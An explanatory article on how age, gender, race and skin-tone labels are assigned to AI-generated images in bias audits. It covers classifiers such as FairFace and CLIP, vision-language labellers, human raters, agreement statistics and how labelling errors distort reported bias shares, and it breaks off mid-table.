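# Labelling age, gender and race in AI-generated images: how reliable the labels are and how their errors change reported bias

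## What a demographic label on a generated image records

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" leaves the doctor's gender, race and age open. To learn what sort of person appears when the prompt doesn't specify one, researchers run an audit, in which they generate many images from chosen prompts, label the gender, race, skin tone or age of the people in them, and report each group's share. Published claims that image generators draw doctors as White men come from such audits. The results depend on the labels, which a labeller assigns. The labeller may be a human rater or a piece of software.

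### From prompt to percentage

In *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians*, Lee, Morcos and colleagues (2024) labelled 82% of the physicians in AI-generated images White and 92.6% men, compared with 63% and 62% of physicians in the United States. They entered four near-synonymous prompts ("face of a doctor in the United States", and variants with "photo" and "physician") into five commercial image generators and collected 50 images per prompt from each, 1,000 in all. They replaced any image that showed a partial face or several identifiable faces. Two raters then labelled each person's gender and race or ethnicity (White, Black, Asian, Latino or other), and the group settled disagreements by consensus. The US figures come from an Association of American Medical Colleges survey covering 886,030 physicians.

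The 82% is an average across image generators whose results varied widely. One generator drew 54% of physicians as White and another 95%, while the share drawn as women ranged from zero to 21%. The wording of the prompt also affects the results, partly because some pictures are easier to label than others. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked in every prompt for a photorealistic, ID-style portrait of exactly one person facing the camera, so that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could classify the person's race more reliably. The drawback is that few ordinary users ask for pictures like that.

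Sampling also introduces error. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, or 100 images for each pairing of occupation and version. With 100 images, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. More images would shrink that margin but would not reduce labelling errors, because a labeller that misreads one woman in ten will do so at any sample size.

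An observed share, the percentage of images that received a given label, is of little use for judging bias without a target to compare it with. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) distinguish two common targets. Demographic parity requires equal shares regardless of real-world proportions, while proportional representation requires the images to match outside statistics such as census or workforce data. The choice of target can determine whether a group counts as overrepresented or underrepresented. Black physicians made up 12% of the images that Lee and colleagues collected, which is twice their 6% share of the profession but about half of what an equal split among the four named groups would give.

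Gupta and Brown compared the same images with both parity and US workforce data. The open-source program DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the images as male, 26 points above parity. Women's share of the images was on average 20 to 31 points below their share in US workforce data, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. The workforce target was itself unreliable for some occupations. For "cleaner" they used 46% female, a weighted average of janitors (about 29% female) and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%), but nobody can tell which of the two a given picture shows. The target also depends on geography. Of the three models that Mucher and colleagues tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from US census figures, but they point out that its many Asian faces bring it closer to the world population.

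### No person behind the picture

An auditor who doubts a label on a photograph of a real person can in principle ask that person, but a generated face has no sitter to ask and no birth date to look up. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) separate intrinsic attributes, such as a person's own gender identity, from extrinsic ones, which are what an onlooker reports seeing. A synthetic face has only extrinsic attributes, just as people readily call the Venus de Milo female and Michelangelo's David male though both are marble. When software assigns an "age" or a "gender" to a synthetic face, its output therefore amounts to a "prediction of a casual observer's report" of what the face looks like.

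A demographic label on a generated image records what is usually called a perceived attribute, meaning the gender, race or age that a viewer reads from the picture. Some researchers prefer not to assign such labels. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues argue that the "fictive humans" in generated images have no inherent gender or ethnicity, only features that viewers take as social markers. They therefore generated 2,040 reference images from prompts naming combinations of gender and ethnicity, sorted these by visual similarity into 24 clusters, and measured which clusters each profession's images fell into. With this method, an auditor doesn't have to label any individual figure as, for example, a Latina woman. But it doesn't produce the simple percentage that most readers of an audit want, and few audits have used it.

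Balakrishnan and colleagues think perceived attributes are solid enough to measure, because different observers gave consistent answers about the same synthetic faces. They treat statistics of those answers as objective quantities. Mucher and colleagues are more doubtful about race, for which they see "no possible ground truth", especially in artificial images; two members of their own team often disagreed. Both positions seem right to me as far as they go, since observers need not be equally consistent about every attribute.

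A label on a generated face is wrong if it differs from what most viewers would report, or from what the prompt asked for. It cannot misstate the person's identity, because there is no person. For an audit, the error that matters is a mismatch with what viewers see, such as software returning "man" for a face that nearly everyone sees as a woman's, because stereotypes reach people through what they see.

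### Where the correct answers come from

To count a labeller's errors, a researcher needs reference labels to treat as correct. These come either from the prompt or from people.

A prompt-specified label records the demographic attributes that the prompt requested. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, prompted two image models for groups of two, three or four people who all shared a stated race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". They kept only the images in which a face detector found the requested number of faces, which gave them 1,832 face crops whose labels they describe as known to be correct. The method is inexpensive and doesn't rely on raters' opinions.

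Treating the prompt as the correct label works only if the image model followed the prompt. When it didn't, a labeller that reads the picture correctly is marked wrong. Smith and colleagues collect cases of this, such as people with White torsos and Black limbs, or a request for a boy feeding a woman that produced a woman feeding a boy. Counting faces, as Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön did, detects a missing person but would not detect a person of the wrong race. The test can also overrate a labeller. If a model exaggerates the features associated with a named group, the test faces will be easier to label than faces from a neutral prompt, and the labeller's score will overstate its accuracy in an audit.

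A human consensus label comes from two or more raters who agree, or who settle on an answer by vote or discussion. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. They call the result a strong approximation of the truth. Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace much less extensively: one of them labelled 50 images and agreed with the software on 48. They acknowledge that agreement between raters can't be measured with a single reviewer.

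Raters can also agree and share a misperception. Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026), in *What is socially constructed about race?*, showed 80 college students in the United States, Sweden and Japan 24 photographs of real people who had stated their own race. In all three countries, the students' labels for White faces matched the sitters' own 93% to 97% of the time. For Latino faces, the match was 52% in the United States, 47% in Sweden and 33% in Japan, and the Swedish students chose "Middle Eastern" 42% of the time. The samples are small, with only 21 US students, but the gap between White and Latino faces is wide. If all the raters come from one country, the labels they agree on will reflect how people there perceive race.

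A generated face has no self-reported identity for raters to get wrong. Problems arise when an auditor compares perceived labels with a census, which records how people describe themselves. Lee and colleagues found that 1% of the physicians in their images were Latino, against 7% in the profession. If raters recognised only about half of Latino faces, as the US students did, they would label under 4% of physicians as Latino even in portraits of the actual workforce, ignoring people of other groups mistaken for Latino. This calculation is rough because the students had "Middle Eastern" and "mixed" as extra options. Some shortfall would remain, but a good part of the published gap could come from comparing perception with self-description.

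### The usual categories

Most audits use two genders, but *A Friendly Face* (2023) has options for "gender neutral" and for no gender information. Balakrishnan and colleagues let observers place a face on a five-step scale from male to female.

Race schemes vary more. FairFace, a widely used face-attribute classifier (a network that predicts gender, race or age from a cropped face), has seven groups: White, Black, Latino or Hispanic, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern. DeepFace has six, with one Asian group and a separate Indian group. Auditors often merge or drop groups to fit their target. For example, Mucher and colleagues kept White, Black, Asian and Hispanic and put everyone else under "other".

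The six-type Fitzpatrick scale for skin tone began as a measure of how skin reacts to ultraviolet light and has few steps for darker skin. The newer Monk scale has ten tones. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a ten-point scale into light (1–3), medium (4–6) and dark (7–10), and uses three age bands: young, middle-aged and older. Other studies define age bands in years. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), for example, uses 0–9, 10–19, 20–39, 40–59 and 60 or over.

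### Accuracy and agreement

Suppose a labeller sorts 100 generated images by gender, and reference labels exist for all of them. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Reference label | Labelled man | Labelled woman | Total | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 76 | 4 | 80 | 95% |
| Woman | 6 | 14 | 20 | 70% |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 | 90% |

The four counts in the middle form a confusion matrix, a table of how often each reference group received each label. With seven race groups it would have 49 cells. Accuracy is the share of all images labelled correctly, here (76 + 14) / 100, or 90%. Class-wise accuracy is the share labelled correctly within one reference group, here 95% for men and 70% for women. Overall accuracy is close to the men's because men make up 80% of the sample. On a sample of 80 women and 20 men, the same labeller would score 75%.

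The bottom row shows the observed share, 82% men. The reference share, calculated from the reference labels for the same images, is 80%. Ten images have the wrong label, but the published percentage would be off by only two points because the four men labelled as women offset four of the six women labelled as men.

Where no reference exists, researchers fall back on how well two raters agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who both answer "man" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

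κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the raters agree, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding the products. With the reference and the labeller in the table as the two raters, p_o is 0.90, p_e is 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.692, and kappa is 0.208 / 0.308, or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because p_e grows when one group dominates the sample, kappas from different audits are not strictly comparable.

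Lee and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 for race and 0.88 for gender between their two raters. Mucher and colleagues checked a random 300 of their images and found 0.786 for race between two humans, and an average of 0.715 between the humans and Gemini. The 0.715 should be judged against the 0.786, because we can't expect a program to agree with two people more than they agree with each other.

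Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of raters, and it copes with missing labels and with ordered categories such as age bands. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the images at random. Alpha for the table above is also about 0.68. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön computed alpha for the labels that FairFace, DeepFace and CLIP (a vision-language model that matches pictures with captions) gave to their 1,832 faces. It was 0.94 for both race and gender. They take this as an independent check on the labels, and it does make random error unlikely. But all three programs could still make the same mistake, which would raise alpha just as agreement on the correct label does.

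## How software assigns the labels

Of the three programs that agreed closely on Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's test faces, FairFace and DeepFace are face-attribute classifiers, while CLIP matches pictures with captions. Several recent audits use a third kind of program, a vision-language model that answers typed questions about an image. An auditor who runs all three kinds on the same pictures can get three different percentages, partly because each uses a different part of the picture.

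### Face-attribute classifiers

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021), in *FairFace*, built a dataset of labelled faces and trained a classifier on it, which auditors now run on generated images under the same name. The code that Kärkkäinen and Joo released starts by running a face detector from dlib, an open-source library, over the whole image. It cuts out each face the detector finds, with a narrow margin, and turns the crop so that the face is upright. A 34-layer network then converts the crop into 18 scores: seven for race, two for gender and nine for age, in bands from 0–2 up to 70 and over. Within each set, a formula called softmax turns the raw scores z into shares that add up to 1:

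p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here p_k is the share for class k, and the sum runs over every class in the set. The face gets the label with the highest share.

DeepFace follows much the same sequence. InsightFace, another open-source toolkit, returns gender and age but not race. MiVOLO also returns only gender and age, but can use the person's body as well as the face. Face++ is a commercial service that processes images on its own servers. Kärkkäinen and Joo noted in 2021 that most commercial providers had stopped offering race labels after incidents of offensive mislabelling. That leaves anyone auditing race with open-source classifiers or one of the other two kinds of program.

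Labelling can first go wrong at face detection. If the detector finds no face, the classifier has nothing to label. If it finds several, the FairFace code returns a separate result for each, and the auditor has to work out which face belongs to the person in the prompt. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) rejected this kind of classifier because it can confuse the main subject with people in the background. Each crop holds only one face, so the confusion comes from the lack of a rule for choosing among the crops. Taking the largest face would usually work for a portrait, but not for *BiasIG*, whose prompts include couples with one partner placed on the left, so a labeller has to know which face is whose.

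Cropping removes most of the clothing, body and background. This is mainly an advantage in an audit of occupations, because a lab coat or hard hat can't influence the label. But people use hair and clothes to judge gender, so a label based on the crop can differ from the impression a viewer gets from the whole picture, which is what the audit is trying to capture. How the crop frames the face also matters. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön cropped faces with MTCNN before applying FairFace, which was trained on faces cropped with a different detector, dlib.

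In the last step, the software labels each face with its highest-scoring group. A face that scores 30% Latino, 28% White and 25% Middle Eastern (invented numbers) is labelled Latino, and in a list of labels it counts exactly as much as a face that scores 99%. Kärkkäinen and Joo also released a version with only four race groups: White, Black, Asian and Indian. That version has to assign the same face to one of these four. If it labels most such faces White, the White share of an audit goes up even though the images are the same.

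Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön wanted only four groups, so they discarded any other label, such as Middle Eastern or Latino, and counted it as an abstention. This happened for 2.5% of their test faces with FairFace and 7.5% with DeepFace, even though their prompts had asked only for the four groups. With an open prompt such as "a doctor", the discarded faces would include people who look Latino or Middle Eastern to most viewers, and the shares of the four groups would still add up to 100%.

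### The judgments inside FairFace

Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census Bureau's race groups when they built FairFace. They treated Latino as a race that people can judge from a face, although official statistics often treat it as an ethnicity. They also made Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian separate groups because these "look clearly distinct". Because they found very few Native American, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander faces, they dropped those groups, so FairFace can never assign those labels.

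Luo and colleagues, by contrast, left out the Latino group, arguing that its members vary so much in appearance that a program could identify them only by relying on stereotypes. The students in the study by Osanami Törngren and colleagues recognised Latino sitters about half the time at best, which supports this view. But without a Latino label, auditors can't tell whether a generator hardly ever draws Latino people, which is one of the things they would most want to know.

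The FairFace dataset contains 108,501 faces, mostly from photographs on Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo paid three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label each face for race, gender and age group. If at least two workers agreed, the researchers accepted that label. If all three differed, three new workers labelled the face, and the researchers discarded it if they also disagreed. The labels were still noisy, so the researchers trained a network on them, ran it over the whole dataset and checked by hand every face on which the network and the workers differed.

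When FairFace labels a generated doctor "White", it predicts what two out of three crowd workers would have said. Kärkkäinen and Joo acknowledge that the annotators' subjectivity is a potential drawback. Perceived race is the right target for a generated face, but FairFace's labels reflect the perceptions of one pool of workers.

The cleaning also removed some of the hardest cases from the training data by discarding faces that six workers couldn't agree on, though an image generator may produce many such faces. The check by hand covered only faces where the network's label differed from the workers'. If most workers made the same mistake about a certain kind of face, the network would learn it, its labels would match theirs, and those faces would not be checked.

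The photographs are also unevenly spread across the world. To keep White faces from dominating, Kärkkäinen and Joo stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. Faces from the other groups therefore come disproportionately from photographs taken elsewhere. Many audits, however, use prompts about American doctors and compare the results with American statistics.

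### Matching captions with CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of networks trained together on some 400 million pictures and their captions from the internet. One network converts a picture into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training moved the vectors of matching pictures and captions close together. Nobody trained CLIP to classify gender or race as such. An auditor who wants to use it as a labeller writes one caption per group, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and computes:

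s_k = (v · t_k) / (‖v‖ ‖t_k‖)

p_k = exp(100 s_k) / Σ_j exp(100 s_j)

Here v is the picture's vector and t_k is the vector of caption k. The similarity s_k is the cosine of the angle between them, and 100 is a scaling factor fixed in training. The label is the caption with the highest p_k.

CLIP's percentages for two captions depend only on the gap between the picture's similarities to them, so one caption can get a high percentage even when both fit badly. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.25 to the "man" caption and 0.23 to the "woman" caption. CLIP labels it "man" at 88%. It would give the same label and percentage to a picture of an empty car park with similarities of 0.16 and 0.14. These similarities are invented, but the percentages are calculated from them as CLIP would do it. CLIP gave every face in Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's study a race label, because their four race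 captions were the only possible answers.

Some auditors try to fix this with a cut-off. A variant called CLIP-Prob discards any image whose winning caption scores under 90%, which by the formula above means a gap of less than about 0.022. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, found that CLIP-Prob also discarded 80.9% of the images in which two human annotators could tell the person's gender. The score reflects how much more closely an image matches one caption than the other, and a clear photograph of a woman in overalls may match both about equally.

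The labels depend on how the captions are worded. With two captions, the label depends only on which side of the dividing line between t_man and t_woman the picture falls. If the auditor changes the captions to "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", the line moves and some pictures get a different label. Race is harder to put into captions than gender. "An Asian person" and "an Indian person" overlap in ordinary English. People who write captions on the internet also seldom mention that somebody is White, so CLIP probably had fewer examples of that description to learn from.

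A more serious problem for audits is that v describes the whole picture, so a kitchen, a building site or a pair of high heels can affect the label as well as the face. If pictures of building sites lie closer to "man" in CLIP's training data, CLIP will tend to label an ambiguous figure on a building site as a man, and the audit will attribute that stereotype to the image generator. The generator may share the association, because many image generators use CLIP's text network to read the prompt. Smith and colleagues describe that network as the first point at which a link between "doctor" and men can enter the image. When CLIP also labels the image, part of the same system is used both to generate the image and to measure its bias.

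Cropping the image to the face first removes most of this risk. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön gave CLIP only face crops, and it was about as accurate as FairFace. That result doesn't apply to audits that give CLIP the uncropped image.

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), an audit of OpenAI's video generator, used both CLIP and three human annotators to label perceived gender and race. The annotators could choose "Other" or "Can't answer". CLIP has no such option unless an auditor writes a caption for it, and such a caption is unlikely to work well because "can't tell" describes the viewer rather than anything in the picture.

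### Vision-language models that answer questions

The third kind of program takes an image and a text instruction and writes a reply, which a short script converts into a label. Earlier audits used BLIP-2, and current ones use general-purpose chatbot models such as GPT-5 mini. Auditors can label something new just by asking a new question. Smith and colleagues found that audits of this type had begun to cover disability and personality traits, which no standard face classifier labels.

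The drawback of a written reply is that it can take any form. The model may refuse to comment on a person's race, return nothing, or write a paragraph in which the script can't find a label. It may also answer differently if asked about the same image again, because these models usually choose their words with some randomness.

*Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) measured how often models fail to give a usable label. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite a chart of the ten Monk skin tones and a photograph of a person, and asked for a number from 1 to 10. The photographs came from a set of 1,515 images of 19 people that accompanies the Monk scale. They ran the whole set three times per model, so each model received 4,545 queries. After they dropped refusals, empty replies and malformed answers, GPT-5 mini had 4,449 usable answers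 and Gemini had 4,467, a loss of about 2% each. GPT-4o mini had 3,365, a loss of 26%.

Maurya and colleagues treat the lost answers as missing rather than wrong, which is reasonable if the losses are random. But if a model refuses more often for some skin tones, or for children, the remaining answers cover a different mix of pictures from the one the auditor started with. Losing 2% of the answers can't change the results much, but losing 26% could.

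They also report that each model's scores hardly changed between the three runs. This suggests that percentages calculated from the labels are stable, but it is weaker evidence that each image gets the same label every time. A model could label 81% of images correctly in every run, but a different 81% each time. An auditor who publishes labels for single images, or compares pairs of images, would need to know how often the same image got the same label.

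GPT-5 mini did best, agreeing with the reference tones more closely than the average of 60 human volunteers. Maurya and colleagues then used it to label 2,515 generated portraits, though they note that they had tested it only on real photographs and that generated faces differ in texture and lighting. OpenAI made both the labeller and one of the three image generators they audited, GPT-5 Image mini, which could have distorted the labels. Nothing in their results shows that it did, but an auditor could rule this out by having a second company's model label a sample.

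Luo and colleagues tested their labelling models on generated images, which is the better test for this purpose. Their BiasIG benchmark has 47,040 prompts with eight images each, or more than 376,000 images for every generator audited, far too many for human raters. They compared CLIP, BLIP-2, two versions of MiniCPM and a small open model called InternVL on 1,000 generated images that ten annotators had labelled. InternVL scored best on average but labelled race correctly less than three-quarters of the time. They then trained it further on 195,028 images from FairFace (more than the number of faces in the dataset, perhaps because Kärkkäinen and Joo distribute each face in two croppings), after which it labelled race correctly in 98.6% of the test images.

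The improvement is large, and it comes from training on labels from the same crowd workers. An auditor who switches from the FairFace classifier to Luo and colleagues' model gets a program that can analyse the whole scene and find the person on the left, but its race labels still depend largely on the same Mechanical Turk workers' judgments of who looks Black or East Asian. Agreement between the two programs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a label is correct.

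The model answers separate questions about sex, race and age for each image. When it replies "unknown", the program clears the conversation and asks again, and it leaves images that keep failing out of the results. Asking again makes sense if the first reply was a technical failure, but less sense if "unknown" was the right answer. A model whose replies can vary will sometimes produce a label on the second try, and that label then counts as much as any other.

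Two question-answering models can also agree with each other but disagree with people. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) used two recent models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, to score how stereotypical generated images are, and compared their scores with those of human raters. Because these are not demographic labels, they are only indirect evidence about labelling. The correlation between model and human scores was 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age, but the scores for some images differed widely. For the prompt "A woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall", people gave one picture an average score of 0.42 and both models gave it 4.00, so an auditor using the second model to check the first would have missed the disagreement with people. For a picture of somebody driving a golf cart at a resort, the average human score was 4.25 and Qwen3-VL's was 0.00.

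### Which labellers audits use

Several kinds of labeller remain in use. In 2025, Lyu and colleagues tested seven programs, CLIP, CLIP-Prob, CLIP-Uncertain, BLIP-2, Face++, MiVOLO and FairFace. Six of the seven had been widely used in earlier audits. Audits from 2026 use the following labellers, among others.

| Audit | Labeller | What it labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Brown | DeepFace | Gender |
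| Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | MTCNN face crops, then FairFace | Gender, race |
| *VEAT* | CLIP, plus three human annotators | Gender, race |
| Luo and colleagues | InternVL trained further on FairFace | Sex, race, age |
| Mucher and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Race |
| Maurya and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Skin tone |

Among the question-answering models in the table, InternVL is available for anyone to download and rerun years later, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash run on their developers' servers. Other researchers can repeat the labelling with those two only while OpenAI and Google keep the same versions available.

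Lyu and colleagues concluded that gender is best labelled by combining detectors with CLIP. Their program, CLIP-Enhance, uses a face detector and a second detector to remove unsuitable images, and CLIP then labels the rest "man" or "woman". The combination helps because the detectors can return "no face" and CLIP can't.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

Developers also audit their own image generators and sometimes publish the results in a system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that the image generator built into GPT-4o drew 79% men and 67% White people when prompts described individuals without giving their gender or race. The figures for its predecessor, DALL-E 3, were 86% and 90%.

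OpenAI attributes these numbers to "automated bias evaluations" but doesn't name the program that assigned the labels or give its error rate. For race, it uses FairFace's seven groups and cites the FairFace paper. It may have run the FairFace classifier, or it may equally have asked one of its own models to choose from FairFace's list. For skin tone, it cites the Monk scale but reports four classes, from light to very dark, without explaining how it reduced Monk's ten tones to four.

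Outsiders can't tell what some of the results mean without knowing which labeller was used. The share of Southeast Asian people is 0% for both generators, whether the prompts asked for individuals or for groups. This could mean that the generators never drew Southeast Asian people, or that the labeller classed them as East Asian. In DALL-E 3's pictures of groups, 61% of people were labelled male and 35% female. OpenAI states that it scaled all the figures to add up to 100%, so the missing 4% is unexplained. Some people may have received no gender label.

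One of OpenAI's measures is especially sensitive to labelling errors. OpenAI generated 20 images for each prompt and checked whether more than one race appeared among them. The proportion of prompts that passed rose from 52% with DALL-E 3 to 85% with the new generator. A single wrong label would make 20 pictures of White people count as mixed. If a labeller mislabelled 5% of White faces at random, 64% of all-White sets would pass (1 − 0.95^20). The improvement may well be real, since both generators presumably went through the same labeller and the White share fell too, but neither proportion is very informative by itself.

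In the same document, OpenAI published error rates for a classifier that checks whether uploaded photographs show children. It caught 97% of the images of children and recognised 78% of the adults as adults; it was tuned to treat doubtful cases as children. The document does not give similar figures for the gender and race labels.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, report how often these image generators produced pictures that break the company's content rules, but neither gives gender, race or skin-tone shares. For Images 2.0, an automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI took the consensus. The same method would also suit demographic labels from a question-answering model. It would reduce the variation between runs, though any mistake that the model makes every time would remain.

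## How people assign the labels and how often they agree

Many audits use people rather than software to label the images. Some pay online crowd workers, collect several votes per image and combine them. Others use two or three trained raters, often the researchers themselves, who settle disagreements by discussion.

### Crowd workers and voting

In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label each image from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They paid an average of $12 an hour, hired only workers with the platform's "Master's" qualification and excluded those who had done poor work in a pilot. The workers recorded whether the picture showed a human, a cartoon or neither, and then the person's gender, race (in FairFace's seven groups) and age band. For guidance, they saw 37 labelled FairFace photographs. Naik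 and Nushi treated an answer as the truth if at least two workers gave it, and if all three differed, they marked the label "unclear" and excluded the image.

Crowd workers have little time for each picture. For *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), 30 people on Prolific, another crowd platform, judged 1,000 items from an experiment on AI-edited portraits. Each person judged 100 items in an estimated 25 to 30 minutes, or 15 to 18 seconds per item. They were paid $3, reported as equivalent to $12 an hour, but earning that rate would require finishing in 15 minutes, or nine seconds per item. At the estimated pace they would earn $6 to $7.20 an hour, which gives them a reason to hurry.

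Studies differ in how they handle images for which no label wins a majority. The annotators for *AI-Face* (2024), a large dataset of AI-generated faces, kept the majority label where there was one and discussed an image only if they had all chosen different labels. Naik and Nushi exclude images without a majority, which takes less work but removes the faces that are hardest to label, and probably removes more people from some groups than from others.

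Voting can also change the shares when there is a clear winner. Suppose a generator draws 100 faces that one viewer in three would call Latino and the other two would call White. If one viewer labels each face, about 33 will be labelled Latino. If three viewers vote on each face, the number drops to about 26, because Latino now needs at least two votes, and with more voters it would fall towards zero. Voting is defensible if a label should record what most viewers see, but the published share would not show that a third of viewers see every face as Latino.

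A plain majority vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. *Diversity in Faces* (2019), a dataset of labelled photographs, had three crowd workers judge the gender and age of each face, and weighted each worker's vote by how well they did on "gold standard" faces with known answers. An auditor of generated faces would have to test workers on photographs or on images whose labels were specified in the prompt.

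The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates each worker's reliability without any known answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for boredom, engagement and similar states, used it in four steps:

1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from the votes.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate each worker's error rates.
3. Work out the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
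4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates fall below a threshold or a set number of rounds is over.

The formula for step 3, as *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) gives it in more general notation, multiplies three workers' votes like this:

support for label y = p(y) × p(z₁ | y) × p(z₂ | y) × p(z₃ | y)

Here p(y) is the share of images expected to have label y, and p(z₁ | y) is how often worker 1 answers z₁ when y is correct, which comes from that worker's confusion matrix. The method chooses the label with the most support.

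Suppose two workers answer "man" for 95% of men but also for 60% of women, while a third is right 95% of the time for both (invented numbers). If the first two label a picture "man" and the third labels it "woman", a majority vote returns "man". Dawid-Skene also takes each worker's error rates into account. If men and women are equally common, the support for "man" is proportional to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045, and the support for "woman" to 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.95, or about 0.342. Dawid-Skene therefore returns "woman", because the first two workers also label most women "man", which makes their votes weak evidence.

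The result also depends on p(y). If the method estimates that 90% of the images show men, the two figures become 0.041 and 0.034, and the same picture gets the label "man". When most images in an audit show men, close cases will tend to be labelled "man", so a count of the final labels may overstate the men's share.

The formula multiplies the workers' probabilities because it assumes their mistakes are independent. If two workers share a misperception, the method may rate them as reliable and the worker who disagrees as unreliable. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) covers a version in which a worker's error rates can differ between groups, so a worker could be good at judging men's ages and poor at judging women's. This helps with an individual worker's weakness, but not with one that most workers share.

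Naik and Nushi used a simple majority vote among three workers, as did *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*. This is understandable for race, because each worker would have to label many images before their confusion matrix across seven groups could be filled.

### Small teams of researchers

Most audits in medical journals use a pair of raters from the research team. Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) used the most elaborate version in *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*. Their raters were twelve medical researchers, six women and six men of nine nationalities. They first rated and discussed a separate practice set as a group. They used the Chicago Face Database, a collection of standardised photographs of people of different ethnicities, for guidance. Two of them then rated each of 9,060 generated pictures of patients without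 seeing each other's answers. If the two differed, a third joined them, and the three settled the label by discussion and majority vote.

Other teams use fewer reviewers and resolve disagreements differently. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2025) had two reviewers rate 1,200 images of hospital executives, while a third compared their spreadsheets and listed the disagreements for the group to resolve. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026) had a third reviewer settle every disagreement.

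When two raters disagree, a third can choose each label about equally often. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of hateful images with animal-like characters, raters disagreed about 141 of the 7,956 pictures generated from text prompts. The third rater called 74 of these hateful and 67 not hateful. Judging hatefulness is a different task from judging race, but a similar disagreement arises when a face looks Latino to one rater and White to another.

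Some teams keep raters' disagreements in their results. An earlier paper by Gisselbaek, Minsart and colleagues, *Beyond the stereotypes* (2024), covered 1,200 images of anaesthesiologists. The researchers mention resolving discrepancies by discussion, but their percentages count all three reviewers' answers, about 300 answers for each prompt and generator. An image that only one reviewer considered non-White therefore counts as a third of a non-White image. For *A Friendly Face*, three researchers rated 408 images from each of three generators, turned their answers into numbers and averaged them.

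Other studies publish almost nothing about agreement. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) sorted 15,000 generated pictures of hospital staff into men and women by eye. The researchers found nearly all of them unmistakable and voted only when something such as a surgical mask hid the face. Every vote was unanimous, but they report no agreement statistic for the other pictures. In *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* (Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues, 2026), two anaesthesiologists rated 4,400 images for sex, age, skin tone, ethnicity and professional role. The paper reports only that overall agreement was above 95%, and a single figure for several attributes can hide weak agreement on one of them.

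### Agreement in published audits

Three other audits report agreement in enough detail to compare. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, Choi, Chung and Sun (2026) had two reviewers rate 1,800 images of critical-care physicians. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) used four annotators with backgrounds in computing, sociology and media studies to label pictures of five occupations. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) used two coders to rate videos from OpenAI's Sora 2. The table gives Cohen's kappa, except for *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, where it gives Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters.

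| Audit | Material | Raters | Gender or sex | Race or ethnicity | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 1,000 images of physicians | 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | not rated |
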